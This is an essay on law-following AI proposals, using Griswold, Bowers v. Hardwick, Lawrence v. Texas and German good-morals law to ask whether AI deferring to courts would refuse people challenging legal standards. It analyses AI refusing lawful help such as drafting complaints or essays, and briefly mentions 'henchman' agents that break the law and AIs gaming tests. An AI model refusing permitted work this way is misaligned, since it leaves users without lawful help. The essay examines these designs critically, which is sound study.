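# Law-following AI and the people who changed the law's moral standards

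## Law-following AI and the morality that courts apply

Law-following AI is a proposal to build AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when their users or operators order them. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer for someone instead of only answering questions. The proposal is one answer to the problem of AI alignment, which is getting AI systems to act within limits that people have chosen. AI companies mostly take those limits from the user's wishes and from rules of conduct that their staff write, while advocates of law-following AI would take them from the law.

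The law keeps changing, though, often because people break it, sue over it or argue that it is wrong. An assistant that respects the law, or that shares the moral views courts currently accept, might refuse to help some of those people.

### Agents and henchmen

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the proposal. It borrows the legal concepts of a principal, who gives instructions, and an agent, who acts on them. A loyal agent works for its principal's benefit, but the developer still has to decide what the agent will do when its principal would gain from a crime. The article compares two designs. An "AI henchman" treats a legal prohibition as one more risk to manage, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop. It will break the law whenever the benefit to its principal outweighs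 the risk. A law-following agent is just as loyal, but only within the law.

The authors care most that AI agents obey the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They do not ask for obedience to every law, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that may turn out to be illegal. They also want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", their term for entities that bear legal duties whether or not they have any rights.

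Their case is strongest for government. Human officials obey the law partly because they fear prosecution and lawsuits, and a henchman has no such fear for itself. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison, the prisoner cannot sue it under that statute, which covers only "persons". The medical staff were deceived, and if the state has strong immunity, the prisoner cannot sue it either. The larger worry is that a would-be dictator, who needs soldiers, police and clerks, could use henchmen in place of people who may refuse.

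The proponents want developers or agencies to show that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in such roles. They are openly unsure about private users, and they claim least about that setting. This matters for what follows because the people who challenge a legal standard are mostly private persons, who would turn to an ordinary commercial assistant.

### Why law and not the developer's values

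The main rival to the proposal is value-alignment, in which the developer gives the agent ethical limits that the user cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues object that nobody elected the developer. They cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. Many critics concluded that the politics of a company's employees were influencing its products. The authors argue that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, because elected bodies must pass it and independent judges interpret it.

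They also describe some practical advantages of law over ethics. People broadly agree on where to find the law (constitutions, statutes, decided cases), but ethics has no comparable list of sources. Legal rules tend to be more precise than moral ones. And when people disagree about what a law means, a court can settle it. These advantages reappear in O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge.

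These are all reasons to prefer the law to a company's private ethics, but they do not show that the law is right on a given point. The proponents acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so, and that the law sometimes compels people to support things they think immoral. Hernandez Delgado (2025) goes further in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, arguing that laws can lag behind social change and carry the biases of dominant groups, so it is only partly true that they express a broad consensus. This objection is strongest for unpopular minorities. A lawmaking process earns its authority by letting people take part and sometimes win, but some groups are shut out of the process or lose every vote.

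O'Keefe and a larger group of scholars have since widened the idea. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys legal alignment, the study of how to make AI systems operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. One part of it is compliance with the content of the law. Another uses lawyers' methods of interpretation, for instance to help a system work out what a vague instruction such as "respect privacy" requires. A third uses legal relationships as models for AI design, including duties such as a trustee's duty of loyalty.

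They describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", meaning that it is necessary for safe and ethical AI but not enough. The law does not address many moral questions and encodes only a small part of what a community values, so a good system will often have to do better than the law requires. This view is sensible where the law requires too little, but if the law requires something wrong, a system cannot do better by complying first and adding kindness afterwards.

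Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They leave the matter open for laws whose injustice is less explicit, since a system that picks which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. They also warn that AI systems which never resist the law, or never contest a settled reading of it, would cause problems too. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise grant that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. Neither group proposes perfect obedience, but neither explains how much disobedience to allow, or by whom. The courts that enforced laws people later regretted seldom saw them as clear cases of injustice.

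### Moral standards inside the law

Much of the law consists of commands, such as not to steal or to file a tax return by April. But applying some laws requires a judgment about what is decent or fair. Good-morals clauses are a clear example. Section 138 of the German Civil Code voids any transaction that offends good morals, but the code does not define good morals.

The courts had to supply a test, and in 1901 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, measured good morals by "das Anstandsgefühl aller billig und gerecht Denkenden", the sense of decency of all fair and just thinkers. *Chronik 1987* quotes this wording and cites its place in the court's reports. The chronicle is Kassandra e.V.'s history of its own work as a self-help association of sex workers in Nuremberg. Its members had reason to know the formula, because until a 2002 statute German courts treated their contracts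 as void for offending good morals.

This decency formula has almost no content of its own, so judges who apply it have to look to the moral opinion of their time. A judge in 1901 and a judge in 2001 could apply the same words in good faith to the same kind of contract and reach opposite results, even if the legislature had not changed the code. "Legal morality" means the moral standards that courts and statutes currently recognise and apply, which may or may not match what is in fact right.

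The formula counts only the opinions of people who think fairly and justly. A lawyer can therefore argue that the people who condemn some conduct are not thinking fairly about it, and that the court has relied on the wrong people's opinions. Judges who share the common view will not easily be persuaded, but the formula's wording allows the argument, so a lawyer who makes it is working within the law.

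Courts outside Germany do this too. The US Supreme Court has long read the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments in light of evolving standards of decency, and negligence law relies on the idea of a reasonable person. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of how jurors judge whether someone should have taken a precaution. The jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should count for more. Language models showed the same bias. The study concerns accidents, not sexual or family morality, so it proves little about a model's views on those. But it suggests that a standard that sounds like an ideal can in practice come to describe what most people already do, and that a model may apply it the same way.

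### The people who change the standard

Kolt and colleagues say that one advantage of law as a target for AI is that it updates "automatically". When legislatures amend statutes or courts reinterpret them, the system follows the new version. This is true enough for the system, but somebody has to bring the change about, usually while the old standard is still in force and most officials accept it. Below, "norm challenger" means anyone who tries to change a recognised moral standard, and three kinds come up often.

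- A test-case litigant brings or defends a lawsuit to get a ruling on whether a law is valid. John Lawrence and Tyron Garner, whom Texas convicted under its sodomy statute, fought the case until the US Supreme Court struck the statute down in 2003.
- A civil disobedient breaks a law on grounds of conscience, usually in public, in order to change a law or policy. Martin Luther King Jr. marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 in defiance of a court order, and went to jail for it.
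- A dissenting advocate argues by lawful means that the recognised standard is wrong. The members of Kassandra e.V., who have campaigned since 1987 for the law to treat sex work like other work, belong here.

Would an AI system that deferred to the standard courts recognised at the time have refused to help the people who later changed that standard?

### Obeying a law and sharing its morality

The answer depends heavily on what "deferred" means, because one can obey the law without adopting its morality. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described an "internal point of view" from which a person accepts a rule as a guide to conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to behave as if they held this attitude, but point out that holding it does not commit anyone to believing the rule is morally legitimate. For example, a civil servant can apply a statute scrupulously and still vote for the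 party that promises to repeal it.

Good-morals clauses show the difference between obeying the law and adopting the morality that courts apply. Courts will not enforce a void contract, but signing one is generally not an offence, and asking a judge to declare it valid certainly isn't. An agent that obeyed German law to the letter could have told a sex worker in 1990 that she would probably lose a suit for her fee, and then helped her write the strongest possible claim. An agent that deferred to the courts' opinion of her work might have declined to help her write it.

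To give that advice, the obedient agent would still need to know what the courts thought. O'Keefe and colleagues write that law-following agents will at least have to engage in "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand what the law is. Like an anthropologist, the agent would have to find out what a society regards as indecent, but it would not have to agree.

Hernandez Delgado doubts that law-following can stay so clear of moral judgment. An AI that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes, and one that follows its spirit has to infer the moral purpose behind the rule, which in practice leads back to value-alignment. This is especially true of a clause like section 138, which has hardly any letter to follow. But an AI can infer a purpose without endorsing it, just as lawyers regularly explain the aim of statutes they deplore, sometimes while attacking them. A more serious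 doubt is that a developer who trains a model by rewarding it for acting on the law's purposes may end up with a model that holds those purposes as its own, and no definition can rule that out.

An AI could merely avoid breaking laws itself, or it could adopt the courts' morality as its own, and there are several positions in between. These positions affect the litigant, the civil disobedient and the advocate differently. King needed help with an act that was illegal when he did it. Kassandra's members asked for nothing illegal, so an AI could have refused them out of deference only if it had adopted the courts' morality.

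## Four ways an AI can defer to the law

A developer who wanted an AI to defer to the law could give it any of four rules, or several at once.

- Own-conduct rule: the AI does not itself break the law. It refuses any action that would be illegal if a person took it in the same circumstances.
- Assistance rule: the AI does not help a person to break the law. It refuses any action that it expects to make someone's illegal act easier, even if giving the help is legal.
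- Prediction rule: the AI treats as lawful whatever it expects a court would hold lawful, and as unlawful whatever it expects a court would hold unlawful.
- Moral-deference rule: the AI adopts the legally recognised moral standard as its own when it decides what to help with.

The own-conduct rule is closest to what the proponents of law-following AI want. As O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, the law does not yet impose duties on software, so strictly speaking an AI has no law to break. The definition therefore compares the AI with a person. Kolt and colleagues make the same comparison, and say that an AI that markets a product should avoid fraudulent claims whether or not the law of fraud applies to it. They find some support in recent Californian and New York statutes, which describe certain AI risks as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion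 or theft if a human committed it.

The assistance rule is familiar from AI companies' usage policies. Kolt and colleagues cite the example of Google's, which forbids customers to use an AI system to engage in or facilitate illegal activity.

An AI can keep any one of these rules and still break the others. If it kept only the own-conduct rule, it could tell a tourist that she is unlikely to get into serious trouble for overstaying her visa. Telling her this is not a crime, but it may well help her overstay. If it kept only the assistance rule, it could refuse to help anyone steal a password and then steal one itself to finish a lawful errand faster. The prediction rule only determines what counts as lawful, so an AI henchman could follow it by correctly predicting the court's ruling, then break the law anyway when the risk to its principal was small. An AI with only the moral-deference rule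 might refuse to draft a sex worker's contract but ignore a filing deadline that nobody considers a moral matter.

An AI that adopted the morality of the courts would not necessarily obey the law, because courts do not treat every illegal act as immoral. The German Civil Code has separate provisions for transactions that violate a statutory prohibition (section 134) and transactions that offend good morals (section 138).

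### When helping is itself a crime

The own-conduct and assistance rules overlap, because helping with a crime can itself be a crime. Lawyers call this accomplice liability. The U.S. Supreme Court described how it works in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen took in nearly $2 million by persuading more than 450 noncitizens to pay for "adult adoptions" that he falsely said would make them U.S. citizens. When one client's visa was about to expire, Hansen advised him to stay in the country. Prosecutors charged Hansen under a statute that forbids encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to enter or live in the United States illegally.

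The Court distinguished two ways of taking part in someone else's crime. Solicitation is intentionally encouraging an unlawful act, and the crime is complete once the encouragement occurs. Aiding and abetting is assisting a wrongdoer with the intent to further the offence, and it requires that someone carry out the wrongful act. Words can be enough for either, but both require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act. Federal law treats a person who aids, counsels or induces an offence as if he had committed it.

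The intent requirement protects people who explain the law or argue against it. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had struck the statute down because, read in everyday English, it seemed to cover a great deal of ordinary speech, including some legal advice to undocumented immigrants. The Supreme Court reversed, reading "encourages or induces" in the narrower sense those words have in criminal law, so that the statute reaches only purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to violate federal law. On this reading, a campaigner can argue that the immigration laws are unjust, and a lawyer can explain what happens to people who overstay, as long as neither is trying to bring about a particular violation. When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, it held that the trial judge should have told the jury it had to find specific intent to convict Hansen. Because the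 testimony conflicted, the court would not treat the omission as harmless.

This is awkward to apply to an AI because people disagree about whether an AI has intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the law should handle offences that depend on a state of mind. Their examples describe only the AI's actions, chosen so that a court could infer the intent if a human had taken them. The own-conduct rule can use the same method. Suppose a user writes that he will break a statute on Tuesday, and the AI works out where he should do it and who should be there to arrest him. A human who did this would look like an accomplice, while one who told him the maximum penalty generally would not.

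The assistance rule doesn't depend on intent, which makes it easier to apply but much broader. Almost any information can make some illegal act easier (a street map helps a trespasser), so a developer has to decide how large a contribution counts as help. A strict version would stop the AI from telling the man the penalty once he had announced his plan, even though hearing it might well change his mind.

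### Five requests

To compare the rules, suppose a statute forbids some private conduct between adults. Courts have upheld it and probably would again, and the judges consider the conduct immoral. Five users who object to the statute, or to the morality behind it, ask an AI for help. One wants to break the statute to get standing, because a court will hear a challenge to a law only from someone the law actually or imminently affects. Another is planning a sit-in, in which protesters occupy a building and refuse to leave.

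The prediction rule doesn't require an AI to refuse anything, so the table combines it with the assistance rule. Under the combined rule, the AI refuses to help with anything it expects a court to hold unlawful.

| Request | Own-conduct rule | Assistance rule | Prediction rule | Moral-deference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a complaint that the statute is invalid | Helps: drafting a complaint is lawful | Helps: the user is doing nothing illegal | Helps: filing the suit is lawful even if the court rejects the claim | Refuses: the suit would protect conduct that the AI considers immoral |
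| Plan a breach in order to get standing | Refuses: a human planner would be an accomplice | Refuses: the plan helps the user break the law | Refuses: the AI expects a court to uphold the statute, so it counts the breach as illegal | Refuses: the breach consists of the conduct that the standard condemns |
| Organise a public sit-in | Refuses: a human organiser would be an accomplice to trespass | Refuses: the protesters will be trespassing | Refuses: a court would convict them of trespass whatever it thought of the statute | Refuses because of the cause; the trespass alone might not matter |
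| Write an essay against the accepted moral view | Helps: writing the essay is lawful | Helps: the essay assists no particular illegal act | Helps: a court would hold the essay lawful | Refuses: the essay attacks a view that the AI shares |
| Judge whether a contract is immoral | Answers: giving an opinion is lawful | Answers: signing a void contract is generally no offence | Says how a court would probably rule | Applies the courts' standard and gives the result as its own opinion |

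The moral-deference rule differs from the other three in how it treats the complaint and the essay. Neither user is doing anything illegal, and professional rules allow lawyers to argue in good faith for a change in the law. An AI that refuses to help these two users must therefore be acting on its moral view of their conduct.

The table's moral-deference verdicts assume that the AI has absorbed only the courts' view that the conduct is wrong. They may look too harsh, because courts also believe that everyone deserves a hearing and is free to criticise the law, and judges regularly hear litigants whose conduct they dislike. An AI that had absorbed these beliefs too would write the complaint and probably the essay. A developer would find it hard to predict which of the two AIs they would get, since an AI trained on judgments that condemn some conduct could pick up the condemnation more easily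 than the fairness of the procedure.

On these requests, the first three rules differ only in how they would have the AI judge the contract, but small changes to the facts would separate them further. If recent decisions had left the statute so weak that a court would probably strike it down, an AI following the prediction rule would help plan the breach, because it would expect the court to find that the user had committed no offence. An AI that went by the statute book would still refuse. The prediction rule can therefore be more generous to challengers, at least once earlier decisions have weakened the law. It still wouldn't help the sit-in, because trespass would remain illegal even if the statute were struck down.

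Asked about the contract, an AI following the prediction rule should say that a court would probably call it immoral, while an AI following the moral-deference rule would say that it is immoral. Users and whoever trains the model could easily miss the difference. The prediction may also be hard to make, because good morals is a standard and not a rule, and people draw on norms as well as facts when they apply it. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which examines whether AI models' judgments of reasonableness track those of humans, makes the same point about that standard.

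### Predicting what a court would do

O'Keefe and colleagues ask, in question 4 of their research agenda, how an AI should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal. The AI could study the legal materials and rely on its own judgment. But it might find that the law gives no definite answer, or it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, which could threaten the stability of the legal order if the AI readily acted on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the AI to act on its prediction of how a court would decide, since people already accept the courts' authority to settle such disputes.

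The idea goes back to *The Path of the Law* (1897), by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone with no interest in ethics who wants to stay out of jail and avoid paying damages. Such a person wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do to him, not how a professor derives a rule from first principles.

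Holmes called the law a record of a people's moral life and said he was not being cynical. He wanted to stop lawyers from confusing law with morals, and he thought the law encouraged this confusion by taking words like "right", "duty" and "malice" from ordinary moral speech. He said that courts had certainly enforced laws that the most enlightened people of the time condemned, and probably still did. So his theory is no argument for moral deference, because on his view, predicting that a court will call a contract immoral doesn't settle whether it is.

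Holmes was also describing how lawyers advise clients. The lawyer predicts the ruling, and the client decides whether to take the risk. A client with a 5% chance of winning may have good reasons to go ahead. If a developer makes an AI's help depend on the prediction, the AI makes that decision for the client. Holmes's theory doesn't support this, so O'Keefe and colleagues would have to defend it on other grounds, such as the harm AI agents could do if they acted on unlikely readings of the criminal law.

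They acknowledge that prediction has limits. Many legal rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, so an AI working for the government would have no ruling to predict. They also ask what the AI may assume about its own influence on the result. An AI that could bribe a judge, hide evidence or talk the president into a pardon might predict a favourable outcome, but this wouldn't make the conduct legal. They compare the AI's task with the "Erie guess", a federal court's estimate of how a state's highest court would rule on an unsettled point of state law. A federal judge making this guess must not count on the swing justice taking bribes. They accept that the prediction theory faces substantial criticism as an account of what law is, but think it might still be a sensible guide for someone who must act under uncertainty.

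Under the prediction rule, the AI has to predict what a court would hold, not what punishment its principal would suffer. If it predicted only punishment, it would become Holmes's bad man, or in O'Keefe and colleagues' terms a henchman. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an AI that knows all the world's laws and financial data and aims to make as much money as it legally can. Such an AI might find loopholes that no human would notice, and the threat of sanctions would do little to prevent this. According to the article, it is an open question whether researchers can build agents that treat the law as binding on them, partly because AI systems tend to find shortcuts through whatever test researchers use to check.

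### Ten challenges with a 5% chance each

Even an AI that predicts court rulings honestly and accurately has a problem with challenges to the law. Suppose ten people in different places want to break the same statute and then argue in court that it is invalid, and each has a 5% chance of success. They all ask for help from an AI that helps only if it thinks a court is more than 50% likely to hold the act lawful. (O'Keefe and colleagues propose no such figure, and are open to letting an AI run some legal risk.) The AI correctly estimates 5% for each person and refuses all ten.

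If the ten had gone ahead without the AI, and their cases were independent, the chance that all ten would fail would have been 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 40%. Each refusal looked sensible by itself, but together they removed that 40% chance that some court would strike the statute down.

The example uses breaches of the statute because the prediction rule, properly applied, would still let the AI draft a complaint that will probably lose. But a developer could easily misapply the rule by training the AI to help only with claims it expects to succeed, and then the same arithmetic would apply to ordinary lawsuits.

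One can still argue that the AI should refuse, because on average nine and a half of the ten challenges fail, and an AI that helped everyone would mostly be helping people commit acts that courts then punish. If the statute banned the sale of untested medicines, few people would want an AI to take part in ten violations for a 40% chance of a favorable ruling. If it banned private conduct that harms nobody, most of the harm from failed challenges would fall on the ten challengers, while a single win could benefit everyone the statute affects. The 50% threshold is the same in both cases because it depends only on the challenge's chance of success, not on what is at stake.

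Real cases are not independent, because judges read one another's decisions. Caputo (2025) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that precedent keeps a judge from departing too far from earlier courts' decisions. The table gives some other ways the ten cases might be related. In each, the first challenger still has a 5% chance.

| How the ten cases are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
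| Independent | 40% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 5% |
| There is a 10% chance that judges have become receptive, in which case each challenge has a 50% chance; otherwise all fail | 10% |
| Each failure halves the next challenger's chance | 10% |
| Each failure adds one percentage point to the next challenger's chance | 63% |

If one high court will settle the matter for everybody, the ten challenges are effectively a single attempt, and the AI does little further harm by refusing to help after the first. If judges may have become receptive, the situation is closer to one described by Holmes, who thought people underestimated how much of the law could be reconsidered after a slight change in public opinion. Nobody can be sure that such a change has affected judges until someone brings a case, so even a challenge that will probably fail is a useful test. After a win, the AI would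 know that its 5% estimate was out of date and could help the other challengers.

An early defeat may create a precedent that makes the next one more likely. But it may also help later challengers by producing a dissenting opinion or showing the next lawyer which argument to drop. The 40% figure therefore shouldn't carry much weight by itself. Still, in every row the challengers had some chance of winning, and the AI would not help them take it.

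### A record that stops changing

The AI gets its 5% mostly from past decisions. Caputo compares precedent in law with training data in AI, since both judges and models respond to a new case by extending patterns in old ones. Kolt and colleagues see it as a strength of the law that courts test rules in real disputes, which builds up precedent and keeps the law close to current conditions. This process depends on new disputes continuing to reach the courts.

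Suppose everyone who wants to challenge the statute relies on the AI and gives up when it refuses. Then no new case reaches a court. A year later the AI consults the same record, gets the same 5%, and refuses again. Its estimate might even fall, because it could mistake ten years without a challenge for ten years without objections. The AI would not find out that its estimate was wrong, because only the cases it discouraged could have shown this.

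O'Keefe and colleagues worry about an AI influencing the courts through improper means like bribery and perjury. But an AI that merely declines to help also influences the courts, and does so legally. Under question 9 of their agenda, they also worry that a single district judge might be able to change how every law-following AI interprets the law, which would amplify that judge's mistakes and peculiarities. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. This would help guard against eccentric rulings, but someone would still have to bring the dispute.

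This feedback loop would be stronger if courts also used AI. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents may come to produce legal doctrine, and Kolt and colleagues warn of a circular process in which AI systems shape the law that then governs them. If one model advised people not to bring challenges and a similar model drafted the opinions in the few cases that reached court, both would draw on the same past decisions.

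In practice the loop would have gaps. Some people would hire a lawyer or use a different AI, and legislatures can repeal a statute without a court ruling. A good predictor would also consider new judicial appointments, decisions in neighbouring states and published criticism, which can change its prediction even when there are no new rulings on the statute. Prosecutors also bring cases that no challenger planned. Someone who has already been arrested doesn't need help to break the law, and the prediction rule gives an AI no reason to refuse to help with the defence, since defending oneself in court is lawful however likely one is to lose.

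## Test cases that start with a broken law: sodomy statutes

American courts may turn away people who object to a criminal law but have not been arrested under it. Federal judges settle disputes between opposing parties and do not give opinions on laws in the abstract. Anyone who wants a judge to strike down a criminal statute therefore has to show that the state has enforced it against them or is likely to, and the surest way to show this is to break the law and get caught.

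Some of the best-known challenges of this kind were to sodomy laws, which made anal and often oral sex a crime. But the problem of standing is easier to see in two earlier cases about contraception.

### A law that hardly anyone enforced

An 1879 Connecticut statute made it a crime to use contraceptives, and the state's general accessory law extended the crime to doctors who advised their use. The plaintiffs in *Poe v. Ullman*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1961, had obeyed both laws. A couple suing as Paul and Pauline Poe had lost three babies to congenital abnormalities. A woman suing as Jane Doe was partly paralysed after a pregnancy, and another could have killed her. Their obstetrician, Lee Buxton, thought contraception was the safest treatment but would not advise them on it while the advice was a crime. They all asked for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' legal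 position that a court can give before anyone breaks the law.

The Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for four of the five, could find only one prosecution in about eighty years, a test case against two doctors and a nurse. The state dropped those charges in 1940 after its highest court upheld the statute. Drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Frankfurter concluded that Connecticut had tacitly agreed not to enforce the law, and he declined to umpire "debates concerning harmless, empty shadows". Justice William Brennan, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the real controversy was over birth-control clinics, which the state had in fact prevented, and he was willing to wait until it arose again.

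Justice William Douglas replied in dissent that no lawyer would tell a client to rely on a tacit agreement. He said that no clinic in the state had dared to give birth-control advice since the 1940 decision. In his view, the doctor and his patients could either flout the law and go to prison or break it secretly and hope not to be caught. He also quoted a Senate report on declaratory judgments, according to which people without them often had to violate a statute to find out whether it was valid.

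An AI that followed the own-conduct, assistance or prediction rule could have helped the Poes from start to finish, because everything they did was lawful. They lost largely because most of the justices saw no real threat that the state would prosecute them.

Estelle Griswold, who ran the Planned Parenthood League of Connecticut, responded by announcing that she would open a clinic. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Griswold v. Connecticut (1965)*, she said she hoped someone would complain and the state's attorney would act to close it, so that the Supreme Court would have to decide. She and Buxton opened the clinic in New Haven on November 1, 1961, and a local father of five complained within a day. When two detectives came, Griswold showed them around, explained how the clinic worked and told them she knew it was breaking the law. Police arrested her and Buxton nine days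 after the opening, and a court later fined them $100 each. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled for them, seven to two.

Suppose Griswold had asked an AI in the summer of 1961 to help equip the clinic and write leaflets for its patients. The accessory law, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griswold v. Connecticut* quotes, covered anyone who "assists, abets, counsels" another person to commit an offence. A human who wrote the leaflets would have risked the same conviction as Griswold, so an AI following the own-conduct rule would have refused. An AI following the assistance rule would have refused too. Both would also have refused to tell a married woman in Hartford which contraceptive to use.

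Under the prediction rule, the answer depends on which court's ruling the AI predicts. Connecticut's courts had upheld the statute more than once, and a New Haven judge was almost certain to convict. But Justices Douglas and John Marshall Harlan had already written in *Poe* that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to married couples, and nobody in the majority had defended it. A good forecaster looking ahead to the Supreme Court might have given Griswold better than even odds. The Erie guess, which O'Keefe and colleagues take as a model, suggests looking to the last court that could hear the case. If an AI looks only to the first court, the prediction rule is much less favorable to challengers.

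A person can challenge a law without first breaking it if the threat of enforcement is real enough. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek a declaratory judgment after police had threatened to arrest him for handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War at a shopping centre. He stopped and left, but his companion carried on and was arrested. The arrest strengthened the man's case by helping to show that the threat against him was serious.

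### Hardwick, and the couple who obeyed

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) allows a close comparison between breaking a law and obeying it. In August 1982, police in Georgia charged Michael Hardwick with sodomy for having sex with another man in his own bedroom. The penalty was one to twenty years in prison. The district attorney decided not to take the case to a grand jury unless more evidence turned up, so Hardwick sued in federal court to strike down the statute. A couple calling themselves John and Mary Doe joined him, saying they wanted to do things at home that the statute prohibited but had been deterred by the law and Hardwick's arrest. The courts heard Hardwick's claim but dismissed the Does' because the couple were in no immediate danger from the statute.

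Hardwick had not planned a test case. He needed help with a lawsuit only after the police had charged him, and an AI following any rule except moral deference could have given that help. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four.

Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, said that bans on sodomy had "ancient roots". Every state outlawed it until 1961, and 24 states and the District of Columbia still did. He called the claim that the nation's traditions protected it "at best, facetious". Hardwick's lawyers argued that most voters' belief that sodomy was immoral could not by itself justify the law. White answered that the law "is constantly based on notions of morality", and that courts would be very busy if they struck down every law based on a moral choice.

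White also wrote that the case did not require the Court to decide whether sodomy laws were wise or desirable. He concluded that Georgia's voters could act on a moral view, without endorsing that view himself. Chief Justice Warren Burger came closer to endorsing it in a separate opinion, which traced the condemnation of sodomy to Judeo-Christian moral standards. A developer who told an AI to adopt "the legally recognised moral standard" would have to specify which legal source it meant. An AI that followed the local criminal code would have condemned Hardwick in Georgia but not in Illinois, which had repealed its sodomy law in 1961. White's opinion would have given the AI no reason to turn Hardwick away, because it left legislatures free to disagree.

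### The arrest that Lambda Legal had waited for

After *Bowers*, gay-rights lawyers wanted another chance at the Supreme Court, but they could not create a test case by breaking the law openly, as Griswold had done with her clinic. A couple who planned to break a sodomy law in private would have needed a police officer to witness it, and Texas told its courts in 1994 that it had not prosecuted anyone for private, consensual sex between adults. Carpenter (2012) recounts in *The Case That Changed History* that Lambda Legal, a gay-rights law organisation, had been waiting more than a decade for such a case when one finally arrived. Ruth Harlow, one of the organisation's lawyers, worried that someone in Texas would reconsider and drop it.

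*Lawrence v. Texas* began on September 17, 1998, when Robert Eubanks called the police and falsely reported an armed man in John Lawrence's Houston apartment. Eubanks was jealous of the attention Lawrence was giving his boyfriend, Tyron Garner. Sheriff's deputies entered with guns drawn and arrested Lawrence and Garner under the Texas Homosexual Conduct law, which made oral and anal sex a crime only between people of the same sex. For *The Unknown Past of Lawrence v. Texas*, the law professor Dale Carpenter interviewed most of the participants, though not Lawrence or Garner. He concludes, tentatively, that the deputies probably never saw the men having sex.

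Carpenter's account makes it hard to believe that activists staged the arrest, as some conservative groups suspected. Neither man had any connection with the gay-rights movement. The clearest crime of the evening was Eubanks's false report, for which he spent more than two weeks in jail. All four rules would stop an AI from helping with a call like that, and they should, since the deputies might easily have shot someone.

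The arrest could still have ended without a challenge to the statute. Ray Hill, a Houston activist, remembered five such arrests in Harris County since 1973. In one, in 1982 or 1983, an officer charged two men for having sex inside a curtained camper. Hill tried to persuade their lawyer to challenge the statute, but the lawyer said his clients just wanted to plead guilty and be done with it. This was a reasonable choice for two frightened men facing a small fine. An AI that gave them sensible personal advice might well have recommended it, without refusing any request.

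In 1998, a man who worked in the county's judicial system heard about the arrests and told Lane Lewis, an activist who tended bar at a gay club. The man's partner, who also worked there, faxed Lewis the arrest report. Lewis phoned Lawrence, offered to find him a free lawyer, and told him the case might go to the Supreme Court. Carpenter withholds the names of the two court workers to protect their jobs. An AI agent doing their work could have followed all four rules and never told Lewis about the arrests, because nobody had asked it to.

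Lawrence and Garner first pleaded not guilty. Their new lawyers wanted to challenge the statute, but a jury that disbelieved the deputies would have acquitted the men and ended the challenge. Both men therefore changed their pleas to no contest. The justice of the peace fined them $100 each, which was too little to allow an appeal, so the defence asked him to raise the fine, and he made it $125. A county criminal court then fined them $200 each, and they appealed again.

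According to The New Republic, the form they signed included the words "I confess that I committed the offense as alleged". Lawrence seems to have told Lewis that he had not been having sex when the deputies came in. If he had told an AI the same thing and asked for help with the form, an AI following the own-conduct rule might have seen a risk of helping him mislead a court. Carpenter thinks the lawyers acted properly as long as they never asserted facts they knew to be false, and he adds that the Supreme Court has accepted guilty pleas from defendants who maintain their innocence. So the rule, correctly applied, would probably have allowed the help, but a cautious AI could easily have misapplied it and ended the case.

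### Was Lawrence's conduct ever illegal?

The Texas appeals court upheld the convictions because *Bowers* was still binding precedent. When the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Texas court's decision to follow it had been "proper."

Kennedy argued that the history in *Bowers* was at best overstated, since the early American laws covered men and women alike, and no state singled out same-sex relations until the 1970s. He also noted that only 13 of the 25 jurisdictions with sodomy laws in 1986 still had them. Andersen, in *Out of the Closets and into the Courts*, counts more repeals by legal challenge than by legislation in those years. Kennedy added that two later Supreme Court decisions had weakened the reasoning of *Bowers*, and that nobody had come to rely on it as people rely on a right. He acknowledged that many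 people condemned homosexual conduct out of deep moral conviction, but he denied that a majority could use the criminal law to impose that conviction on everyone. He adopted the position of Justice John Paul Stevens, who had written in dissent in 1986 that traditional moral disapproval of a practice is not a sufficient reason to ban it.

Kennedy also wrote that *Bowers* "was not correct when it was decided". If so, Texas had no valid law against what the deputies accused Lawrence of doing in 1998. An AI that had refused to help him because the act was illegal would have been wrong about the law, although nearly every judge in Texas would have agreed with the AI. Griswold's clinic was in the same position. Someone who wins a test case turns out not to have broken a valid law, but no one can confirm this until the court rules.

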